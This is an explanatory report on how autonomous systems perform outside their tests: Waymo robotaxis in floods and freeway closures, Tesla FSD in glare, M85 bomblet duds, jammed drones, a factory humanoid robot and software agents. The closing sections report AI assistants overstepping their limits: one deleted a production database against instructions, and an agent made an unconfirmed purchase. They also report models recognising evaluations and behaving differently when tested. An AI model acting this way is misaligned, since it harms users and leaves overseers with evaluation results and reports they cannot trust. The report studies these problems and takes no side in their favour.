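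The weekly comparison also depends on knowing how far the vehicles drove in rain. Consumer Reports asks that any US reporting rule cover the miles driven with the system engaged and whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain (ODD) when something went wrong. Breaking those miles down by weather would allow a direct check of the rain claim.

The UN forum has extended the drafting group's mandate by three years. Lists of topics for further work, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, include the safety-case requirements, software updates and the practical side of in-service monitoring. A separate workshop on applying the rules first met on 15 October 2026. Despite its objections, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the GTR as a first step that has to evolve with the technology.

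## What has the road record shown when conditions changed?

Independent researchers have found that Waymo's driverless cars crash about a third as often as human drivers in the same cities. In 2026, cars from the same fleet drove into floodwater and entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Both findings can be true because the crash study covers city streets up to the end of 2024, while the later failures happened in conditions that were rare or new for the fleet, and hardly any of them ended in a collision.

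### The crash rate on city streets

Teoh and colleagues compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even light scrapes to the federal government, so the researchers first picked out the crashes that an ordinary driver would also have reported. They read Waymo's description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name.

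The researchers started with 1,692 reports from all robotaxi companies. Removing duplicate reports of the same event left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They kept incidents in which a supervisor took over at the last moment to avoid an impact, so that a late takeover couldn't remove a crash from the system's record. They also dropped two reports with too little information, which left 736 incidents.

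Two of the three researchers had to agree on how to code each incident, and the researchers discussed the cases on which they differed. They always coded a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They coded 80 incidents as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable, and counted both to be cautious. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

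Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in those years and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 32% of the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 40%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Judgments about minor bumps could greatly change the result. Counting all 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars would give 7.4 per million miles, or 1.8 times the human rate, while counting only the 25 clearly reportable ones would give 0.5. But Waymo would lose its advantage only if at least 139 (45%) of the 308 incidents the researchers left out were crashes that people normally report.

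The federal reports provide a partial check because they record whether police were involved. Police were involved in 16% of the incidents coded as not reportable, 42% of those coded as possibly reportable and 68% of those coded as reportable. Teoh and colleagues conclude that they probably counted too many robotaxi crashes rather than too few. Their percentages don't clearly support this, since they imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless incidents, police were involved in about 83 of them, or 1.7 per million miles, which is still 59% below the human rate.

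Some of the detailed results are much less certain than the total. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Only three crashes involved cyclists, so Waymo's rate for those crashes could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate. Injury crashes were 81% rarer, partly because 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

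### Results in each city

The overall figure combines four cities with very different amounts of driving. The second-to-last column shows the range of crash rates compatible with each count at 95% confidence.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Compatible rates | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 0.7–1.6 | 4.63 |
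| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 1.0–2.3 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 0.4–2.5 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 0.4–13 | 3.48 |

Waymo's rate in Austin looks slightly worse than the human rate, but it is based on only two crashes. The true rate could be an eighth of the human rate or almost four times that rate. This is too little data to call Austin a failure, just as half a million miles without a crash would be too little to show that a system is safe.

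Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is only 35%, and the choice of benchmark may explain much of why it is so small. The human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly within the city. Chen and colleagues put the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would be 73% below that, although the two studies cover different periods and count crashes slightly differently.

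The mix of cities hardly affects the overall comparison. Phoenix accounts for 56% of Waymo's miles but 43% of the human miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the human average from 4.06 to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%.

### Wet roads, dark roads and fast roads

Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, and nobody has published how far Waymo's cars drove on them. If wet roads made up 5% of the distance, the crash rate there was 0.8 per million miles, lower than Waymo's rate on dry roads. If they made up 1%, it was 4 per million, about three times the dry rate. More than half of the driving was in Phoenix, a desert city, so the share on wet roads may well have been small.

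Waymo's cars had 41% of their crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, but they also do an unusually large share of their driving at night. Without mileage by time of day or lighting, these percentages can't show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are better at driving in the dark.

The study also contains little evidence about fast roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, and none were on roads with limits above 45 mph. Only 8% of the human crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less. The researchers excluded freeways from both the Waymo and human figures because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. The comparison is therefore fair, but we can't use it to predict how Waymo's cars would do on freeways.

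### Floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and Transport Topics reports that the incident happened in San Antonio.

According to Waymo, the defect is that on faster roads a car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane. The sensors had detected the hazard, so the fault was in what the software did next. A test that scored only detection would have recorded a success, as in the Toyota's worst run with water on its windshield.

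Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and Waymo believed all of them had the defect. As an interim remedy, the company narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) by adding weather restrictions and changing the cars' maps to keep them away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Waymo called these restrictions "additional", which suggests that it already had some. If so, flooding was a known hazard in the terms of ISO 21448, but its boundary was in the wrong place.

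The size of the recall doesn't indicate how often the failure happens. Waymo's filing describes one event, and by then the fleet had driven about 230 million miles without a driver. That is a tiny rate per mile, but the failure rate on flooded fast roads depends on how many of them the cars met. It would be one in ten if they had met ten, and one in a thousand if they had met a thousand. A company can estimate its cars' performance in floods only if it also counts the floods they handled correctly.

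The interim remedy failed its first hard test a month later, when a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta on 20 May. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first pulled over for safety into a flooded church parking lot, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road, at normal speed according to Knudsen, and stopped for several minutes before getting out on its own. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge after taking the lane with more water, while other cars got through in the lane beside it.

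Waymo said the flooding began before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood advisory. The company uses other inputs besides these alerts, but the case shows the weakness of an operational design domain (ODD) that depends on forecasts. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which no weather service would predict.

Waymo said that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were held up for a while. It suspended service there. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a wider pause that month in Georgia and Texas because robotaxis were entering flooded streets. A pause prevents this while it lasts, but it leaves passengers without a ride and doesn't make the cars better at judging water.

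The permanent fix was still in development when Waymo filed the recall. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have published one.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo deliberately extended its ODD to include freeways. In November 2025, it began offering freeway rides to some passengers around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described full autonomy on freeways at the time as "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master".

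On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo limited its freeway driving until it had changed how the cars recognized closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo then stopped freeway rides and recalled 3,871 systems.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second problem is hard to find by testing one hazard at a time, because a car might stay out of a closed lane when the road is otherwise clear but enter it to avoid something it treats as more dangerous.

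These 13 events happened on only three days, seven of them on one day. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a closure that one car mishandles can trip up the next. Human drivers make mistakes at closures too, but their habits vary. If a fleet usually does well but several of its cars occasionally enter a closure on the same night, its average failure rate may understate the danger to a road crew.

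Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update was meant to help its cars recognize construction zones better, give those zones more priority and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a closure.

The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, gives these dates. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo can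 still test there with specialists at the wheel. It has also suspended driverless freeway rides in other states.

The ban will stay until Waymo shows the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The department hasn't said publicly how many closures the cars must handle correctly. Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an error to show, by the 3/n rule, that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. It could stage many of these closures on a track or in simulation, but it would have to vary the cones, signs and surrounding traffic realistically.

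On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. It told NHTSA that the incidents happened in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The remedy is still in development. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less authoritative account of the filing, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, and puts the recall at 4,488 vehicles.

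We can't tell from the number of known events whether the June update helped. There were 13 in about five weeks of spring and 11 in a similar period of autumn, but Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage for these periods or the number of closures its cars passed. The rate per mile fell by more than 70% if the cars drove three times as far on freeways in the autumn, but by only about 15% if they drove the same distance. The California department didn't need to know which was true before acting, because either rate could put road workers in danger again.

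### Police signals and school buses

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars handle intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision that AutoSpies dates to 8 May 2026. An officer signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

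The car had recognized the officer's signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. To reveal this fault, engineers would have to hide the officer partway through a test. Keeping the officer in full view would not reveal it, however often they repeated the test or changed the officer's uniform. Waymo says it has already fixed the fault with an update, which it finished installing on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

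Waymo's experience with school buses is a reason to check such fixes on the road. In December 2025, the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had already updated the software by then. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

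In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman had already questioned in June 2026 how well Waymo validates its rapid updates. Koopman also raised as open questions whether a move toward end-to-end machine learning had made faults harder to repair, and how many other quick fixes the public hasn't heard about. Repeat violations don't prove that a fix had no effect, because it may have reduced violations without ending them, and a growing fleet will meet more school buses. But problems with flooding, freeway closures and school buses all recurred after Waymo had taken steps against them, so a company's statement that it has deployed a fix is weak evidence that the fix works.

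### Tesla's supervised system in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver assistance system, so in each crash the system failed to respond and the driver failed to step in. The agency opened the inquiry in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026, it had counted nine, with one injury and one pedestrian death (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

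Investigators are looking at the system's degradation detection, which gave no warning or warned only just before impact in the crashes they reviewed. They also learned from Tesla's answers of crashes beyond the original four. In those, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare, fog and dust are common enough on the road that a test team would have known about them.

Tesla began developing an update to this function in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has since announced a method of processing raw camera data that it says eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its inquiry, it didn't know which cars had the new method or when they had received it.

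The real number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently. Investigators believe this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The count also leaves out crashes that attentive drivers prevented.

But nine crashes don't show that the system is worse than a person driving alone. People also crash in fog and low sun, and the preliminary stage of the inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* gives 3.2 million for the engineering analysis that followed, which is often the last stage before a recall.

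In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the kind of data that testing in bad conditions should produce. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

Such distances could be compared directly with stopping distances. The formula in the NIST study gives a stopping distance of about 88 m for a car at 65 mph on dry pavement if the system reacts within one second, and about 132 m if a driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over and brake. Suppose the system detected a stopped car at 150 m in clear air and 60 m in glare. Either the system or the driver could stop in time in clear air, but neither could in glare unless the driver saw the stopped car before the cameras did or the moving car had already slowed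 down.

NHTSA also asks in the letter about the design of the tests. It wants to know how many examples in Tesla's training, validation and test data show fog, glare or airborne dust, and how often the detection function raised false alarms or missed real problems. It also asks why Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound in 2024. A silent yellow warning is less annoying in good weather, but drivers can miss it more easily in bad weather.

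The agency also lists statements that might lead drivers to expect too much. Tesla has said the system can drive in "whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said it can operate in all conditions. Drivers who believe this will use the system more in fog and snow, which changes its operational profile, and may supervise it less closely there. A test record from ordinary weather would then be out of date even if the software stayed the same.

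Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result since. The inquiry won't settle how well the system copes with every kind of bad weather, because NHTSA excludes rain and darkness that wipers and headlights can deal with. NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so it could use the answers to calculate an overall crash rate for the supervised system, but not a rate in fog.

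### Crashes and failures without mileage

Crash counts alone don't show whether cars are getting safer, because they can also rise when the cars drive more miles. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. But the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

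This is still true of most other robotaxi companies. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, the former General Motors subsidiary, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because they had no usable mileage data. IIHS considers the current federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of robotaxi service.

The crash reports also have gaps. Companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read, and all of some. The federal database shows whether the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before a crash, but not always whether the software or a person was driving at impact. It also doesn't distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only gives it advice. An amendment in June 2025 raised the damage threshold for reporting, which should remove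 many trivial incidents but makes crash counts from before and after that date harder to compare.

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report monthly mileage for each location, separating driverless and supervised miles. Researchers could then calculate a crash rate for each fleet, but they would also need mileage by condition to calculate rates for rain, fog or darkness. Operators already know where each car was and when, so they could match trips with weather radar, much as Stevens and colleagues did with fatal crashes, without adding equipment to the cars.

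Crash rates miss many of the failures of 2026. If a car wrongly drives through a construction zone but hits nothing, the trip adds miles and no crash, so the measured crash rate falls slightly. Recalls do record such failures, but the number of recalls depends on how readily a company finds and admits a fault. Waymo owns its cars and can examine each trip, and it recalled its fleet after a single event in floodwater. Tesla had issued no recall over nine crashes in poor visibility by the time of NHTSA's letter in July. Ranking the two companies by their recalls would make Waymo look worse for acting sooner.

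## Do munitions, drones, robots and software agents show the same gap?

The M85 artillery bomblet provides the clearest comparison between testing and real use. In Norwegian tests in 2006, 1.1% failed to explode, but about 11% had failed at three places in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired them that summer. Drones also do badly under radio jamming in Ukraine, though few published figures compare the same drone with and without jamming. One humanoid robot, however, reportedly lost little accuracy when it moved from the laboratory to a car factory. Software agents can fail several times as often when someone merely rewords their instructions.

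### The M85 bomblet in Norway and Lebanon

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters many small explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Those that don't explode, called duds, can kill civilians years later. The M85 bomblet has a mechanical fuze that makes no choices, so it is automatic rather than autonomous. It is still a useful precedent because governments relied on its failure rate. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74% would be duds, and several states wanted a planned treaty to exempt bomblets that failed less than 1% of the time.

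*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) checked such claims on the ground. King was a bomb disposal specialist, Dullum worked for Norway's defense research establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and unexploded bombs. Israel had not released its firing records, so they used the debris to work out how many bomblets it had fired. Each shell carried 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing and a detachable base. Clearance teams counted these parts and searched for duds on the surface and down to 20 cm.

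| Place | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, weaker firing charge | 128 | 6,272 | 58 | 0.9% |
| Norway, stronger firing charge | 64 | 3,136 | 46 | 1.5% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | 4 | 196 | 19 | About 10% |
| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | About 12% |
| Lebanon, valley at Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | About 12% |

The Lebanese sample is biased, as King and colleagues acknowledge, because they learned of a site only if somebody had reported duds there. The bias is too small to explain the difference. At the Norwegian rate, 58% of shells would leave no duds and go unreported. The other 42% would leave an average of 1.3 each, so a sample of only those shells would show a dud rate of 2.6%. Only about one shell in 60,000 would leave six or more duds, as the shell at Bafliyah did.

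The Lebanese figures could also be too low. They leave out shells that opened too close to the ground or not at all, because these failures are weak evidence of the bomblet's own reliability. Three such shells at Bafliyah left 43 duds, which also endangered the villagers. Including these shells would raise the dud rate there from 12% to 25%.

The manufacturer's side counted only "hazardous" duds, meaning those whose fuze had fully armed, and got a rate of 0.06%. But when Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds through a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, 18 of them exploded.

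### Soil, slope, vegetation and handling

An M85 bomblet weighs about 300 grams and explodes when it hits something hard. Mud, snow or thick vegetation can cushion the impact. The bomblet also trails a ribbon that steadies it and helps arm the fuze, and the ribbon can catch on a branch.

On a slope, a small error in the map or the range can change how high above the ground the shell opens. If it opens too low, the bomblets have too little time to arm. Gun crews can also damage shells through rough handling or set the fuze wrongly, and are more likely to make these mistakes when tired or under fire.

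The Norwegian test range was a flat field of sand and gravel, and a trained crew did the firing. In 1999, testers planted spruce trees on the range to test the effect of vegetation. No bomblets caught in them, so the testers concluded that vegetation made no difference. In Lebanon, many bomblets caught in olive trees, which the test had not included.

However, these factors probably don't explain most of the gap. King and colleagues describe conditions in Lebanon as favorable, with mostly hard ground, light vegetation, good weather and professional crews who were not under return fire. Two of the three sites were on stony or hard soil. The dud rate could therefore be higher in a muddy forest.

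A stronger firing charge may explain part of the gap. It makes the shell spin faster, which can damage the bomblets as they leave it. In Norway, the stronger of the two charges raised the dud rate by 60%, and some Israeli guns can fire with an even stronger one. The bomblets in Lebanon were also older, at about 16 years compared with eight or nine in Norway, though King and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

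In Norway, only 9 of the 104 duds were armed. In Lebanon, about half were, so roughly 5% of all the bomblets there had armed but not exploded, more than 50 times the share in Norway. Damage while leaving the shell usually stops a bomblet from arming, so it can't be the main cause of the armed duds. The main cause could be a faulty detonator or an impact too soft to set off the bomblet.

An armed M85 should explode even after a soft landing, because it has a self-destruct mechanism that fires a few seconds later. The Norwegian tests hardly tested this backup, because the impact fuze worked so well on hard gravel that only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets needed it. It failed in nine of those 35. If soft ground stopped the impact fuze from working in 10% of bomblets and the backup failed at the same rate, 2.6% would remain as armed duds, in addition to about 1% that never armed. A test on gravel can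 therefore give a low failure rate while providing almost no evidence about the self-destruct mechanism, which matters most in mud.

Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study in 2025 after Lithuania, citing improved safety mechanisms, left the treaty banning cluster munitions. In its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), the organization says that no new cluster munition changes the study's main conclusions. It campaigns against these weapons, so readers may discount that judgment, but the count of duds and casings doesn't depend on that judgment.

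### Drones under radio jamming

Radio jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, or drown out the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. In Ukraine, pilots fly many attack drones by watching live video from the drone's camera. Watling and Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60–80% of these drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill.

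Drones fail because of bad weather, faulty parts and pilots' mistakes as well as jamming. The estimate shows that failure is common in use, but it has no matching figure for the same drones on a quiet test range, so it can't show how far a particular test was wrong.

Daniel Patt, a defense researcher, told the US Congress in 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The 70% figure was soon out of date even though it came from combat, and tests with jammers would have had the same problem unless they used the equipment Russia was about to deploy.

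More autonomy can reduce the damage. In a 2025 study for the American think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar estimated that manually flown drones succeed 10–20% of the time, and drones that steer themselves to the target 70–80% of the time. Self-steering drones no longer need the radio link once their onboard software has locked on to a target. The estimates come from the field, not a controlled comparison, and pilots may have used the better drones on easier targets, but such a large improvement would be hard to explain by the choice of targets alone.

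A drone that relies on a camera instead of radio has to distinguish a vehicle from its surroundings, so smoke, darkness and camouflage matter more. Some drones instead trail a fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't block but which can snag or break. Testing only with stronger and stronger jammers would miss both kinds of failure.

### The Defense Department's advice on varied environments

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the variety of conditions as a central difficulty. A person operating a machine notices when something looks wrong and adjusts. An autonomous system has to observe, interpret, decide and act by itself across a wide range of environments and missions, so testers have to examine all four steps in all those conditions.

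The guidebook warns that AI components whose workings nobody can inspect will perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. It also warns that requirements are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. For example, a requirement that a vehicle "operate in rough terrain" doesn't specify how steep a slope to test.

No single method solves this, so the Department of Defense recommends several. Testers can combine real equipment with simulated surroundings, randomize conditions automatically, search for outliers, and look for the boundary between conditions where the system works and conditions where it fails. In adversarial testing, people try to make the system fail. Testing should continue after the military accepts the system, since missions change. Its guidebook also recommends assurance cases, which resemble the safety cases that the new UN rules require for cars.

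This is advice, and it sets no minimum number of environments. It covers only military systems that act physically and make fairly complex decisions, so it would exclude an M85, which is too simple, and an office software agent.

### A humanoid robot on the production line

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new robot-control model in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, used the model on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), the robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time.

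Some conditions did vary. The brackets lay loose in the bins, the order changed from car to car, and there were two plants. But the robot did one job with one family of rigid parts, indoors, at a prepared workstation. It didn't have to handle cloth or find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen.

The pilot is also evidence against a large gap. Apptronik's chief executive said, according to Infobae, that the models improved greatly with a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. One would expect this when engineers know exactly where a machine will work and can train and test it for that place.

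More varied tasks produced much lower success rates a few months earlier. In July 2026, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced the previous model, which could walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a shelf. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's results for Apollo robots with two kinds of hand:

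| Task for the July model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick up objects from a table | 68.4% |
| Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

The robot succeeded nine times in ten at unscrewing a bulb but barely one time in three at screwing one in. A customer who saw only the first figure would overestimate how well it changes bulbs.

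The model changed too, so the difference between these results and the 96% doesn't measure the environment's effect. In DeepMind's laboratory, the November model's success rates were 30–100% higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task. A 30% increase would raise the table figure from 68% to 89%, but the floor figure only to 59%. To isolate the environment's effect, DeepMind would have to run the November model on the same bracket task with, for example, oily parts, dim light or a misplaced bin.

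The meaning of 96% also depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attempt is one bracket and a tray holds ten, only about two-thirds of trays would be free of errors, assuming the errors are independent and the robot doesn't correct them. If the 96% came from 50 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the remaining 4% to be hard to eliminate. Parada added that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many tasks. A company that wants an impressive success rate therefore has a reason to pick a narrow job, which may also be the right choice for a factory.

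### Software agents: wording, repetition and faulty tools

A software agent's environment consists of the instructions people give it, the tools and web pages it uses, its permissions and the other users of the same systems. Under benign conditions, a customer's request might be clearly worded and a booking service might always respond. In use, the customer may change their mind halfway through, and the booking service may time out.

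*ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures the effect of such changes on two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 1,280 runs of tasks such as scheduling, travel and customer support. The agents failed 3.1% of the time with the original instructions. When the researchers reworded the instructions moderately without changing what the user wanted, the failure rate rose to 11.9%, almost four times as high. In separate tests with faulty tools, the most damaging fault was rate limiting, in which a service refuses requests because the agent has sent too many.

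In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. They found that accuracy rose considerably across 24 months of model releases, but reliability improved only slightly. They say research is most needed on consistency and on the ability to predict when an agent will fail.

Their measure of consistency uses repeated runs. If an agent completes a given task in a share p of its attempts, that task scores

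(2p − 1)²

and the researchers average the scores over all the tasks. Suppose two agents each have an overall success rate of 80%. The first always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, so it scores 1. The second has an 80% chance on every task and scores only 0.36. Users can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent. With the second, a task that worked yesterday may fail today, and the chance of completing it eight times in a row is only 17%. A test that runs each task once can't distinguish the two agents.

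Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the success rate under changed conditions by the original success rate. This can make a large increase in failures look small. For example, the rewording results from *ReliabilityBench* would give a robustness score of 0.91, even though the failure rate nearly quadrupled.

Rabanser and colleagues keep harmful actions out of their overall score because averaging could hide one disaster among many harmless runs. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database after being told not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. An average success rate would give the database deletion the same weight as a task failed over a misplaced comma.

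### From one task to a hundred

A failure rate of 1% per task sounds low, but an office may give an agent a hundred tasks in a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same calculation applies to one long job with a hundred steps, if any mistake ruins the job and the agent doesn't correct its mistakes. To keep the chance of at least one failure in a hundred tasks to 1%, the failure rate per task has to be about 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

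It matters a great deal whether an agent's failures are independent from one task to the next. Suppose an agent works perfectly for 99% of users but fails on every task for the remaining 1%, whose accounts have unusual permissions. Its average failure rate is still 1%, but over a hundred tasks, a randomly chosen user has a 99% chance of seeing no failures and a 1% chance of seeing a hundred.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

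A company might test a model on 1,000 requests before releasing it to people who send a million a day. If none of the 1,000 leads to a dangerous answer, then by the 3/n rule there could still be up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, get more information from such a test by measuring how close each request came to causing a dangerous answer.

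For each request, the researchers estimate how often the model would produce the unwanted answer if it received that request many times. Most of these rates are tiny. The researchers then use the highest ones and extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums, to predict the highest rate among many more requests.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing an unwanted answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, it falls to about 1.2 at a million requests. The riskiest request would then produce the unwanted answer about 6% of the time, even though the original test would almost certainly not have produced it.

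Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behavior, including help with making dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This is an advantage over counting failures. A car's crash record contains no such probability for each trip, though near misses serve a similar purpose. But the method depends on the test requests coming from the same mix as the later ones. If the company tests only polite questions in English, the forecast applies only to more polite questions in English.

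### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models, rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

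When Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to test recognition in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that recognizing a test can affect a model's behavior, though a model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave better in it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. The measured rate would be 0.2%, a fifth of the real one. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its emissions software to detect tests, whereas a language model can learn during training to recognize them without anyone intending it.

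### Where the comparison with physical systems breaks down

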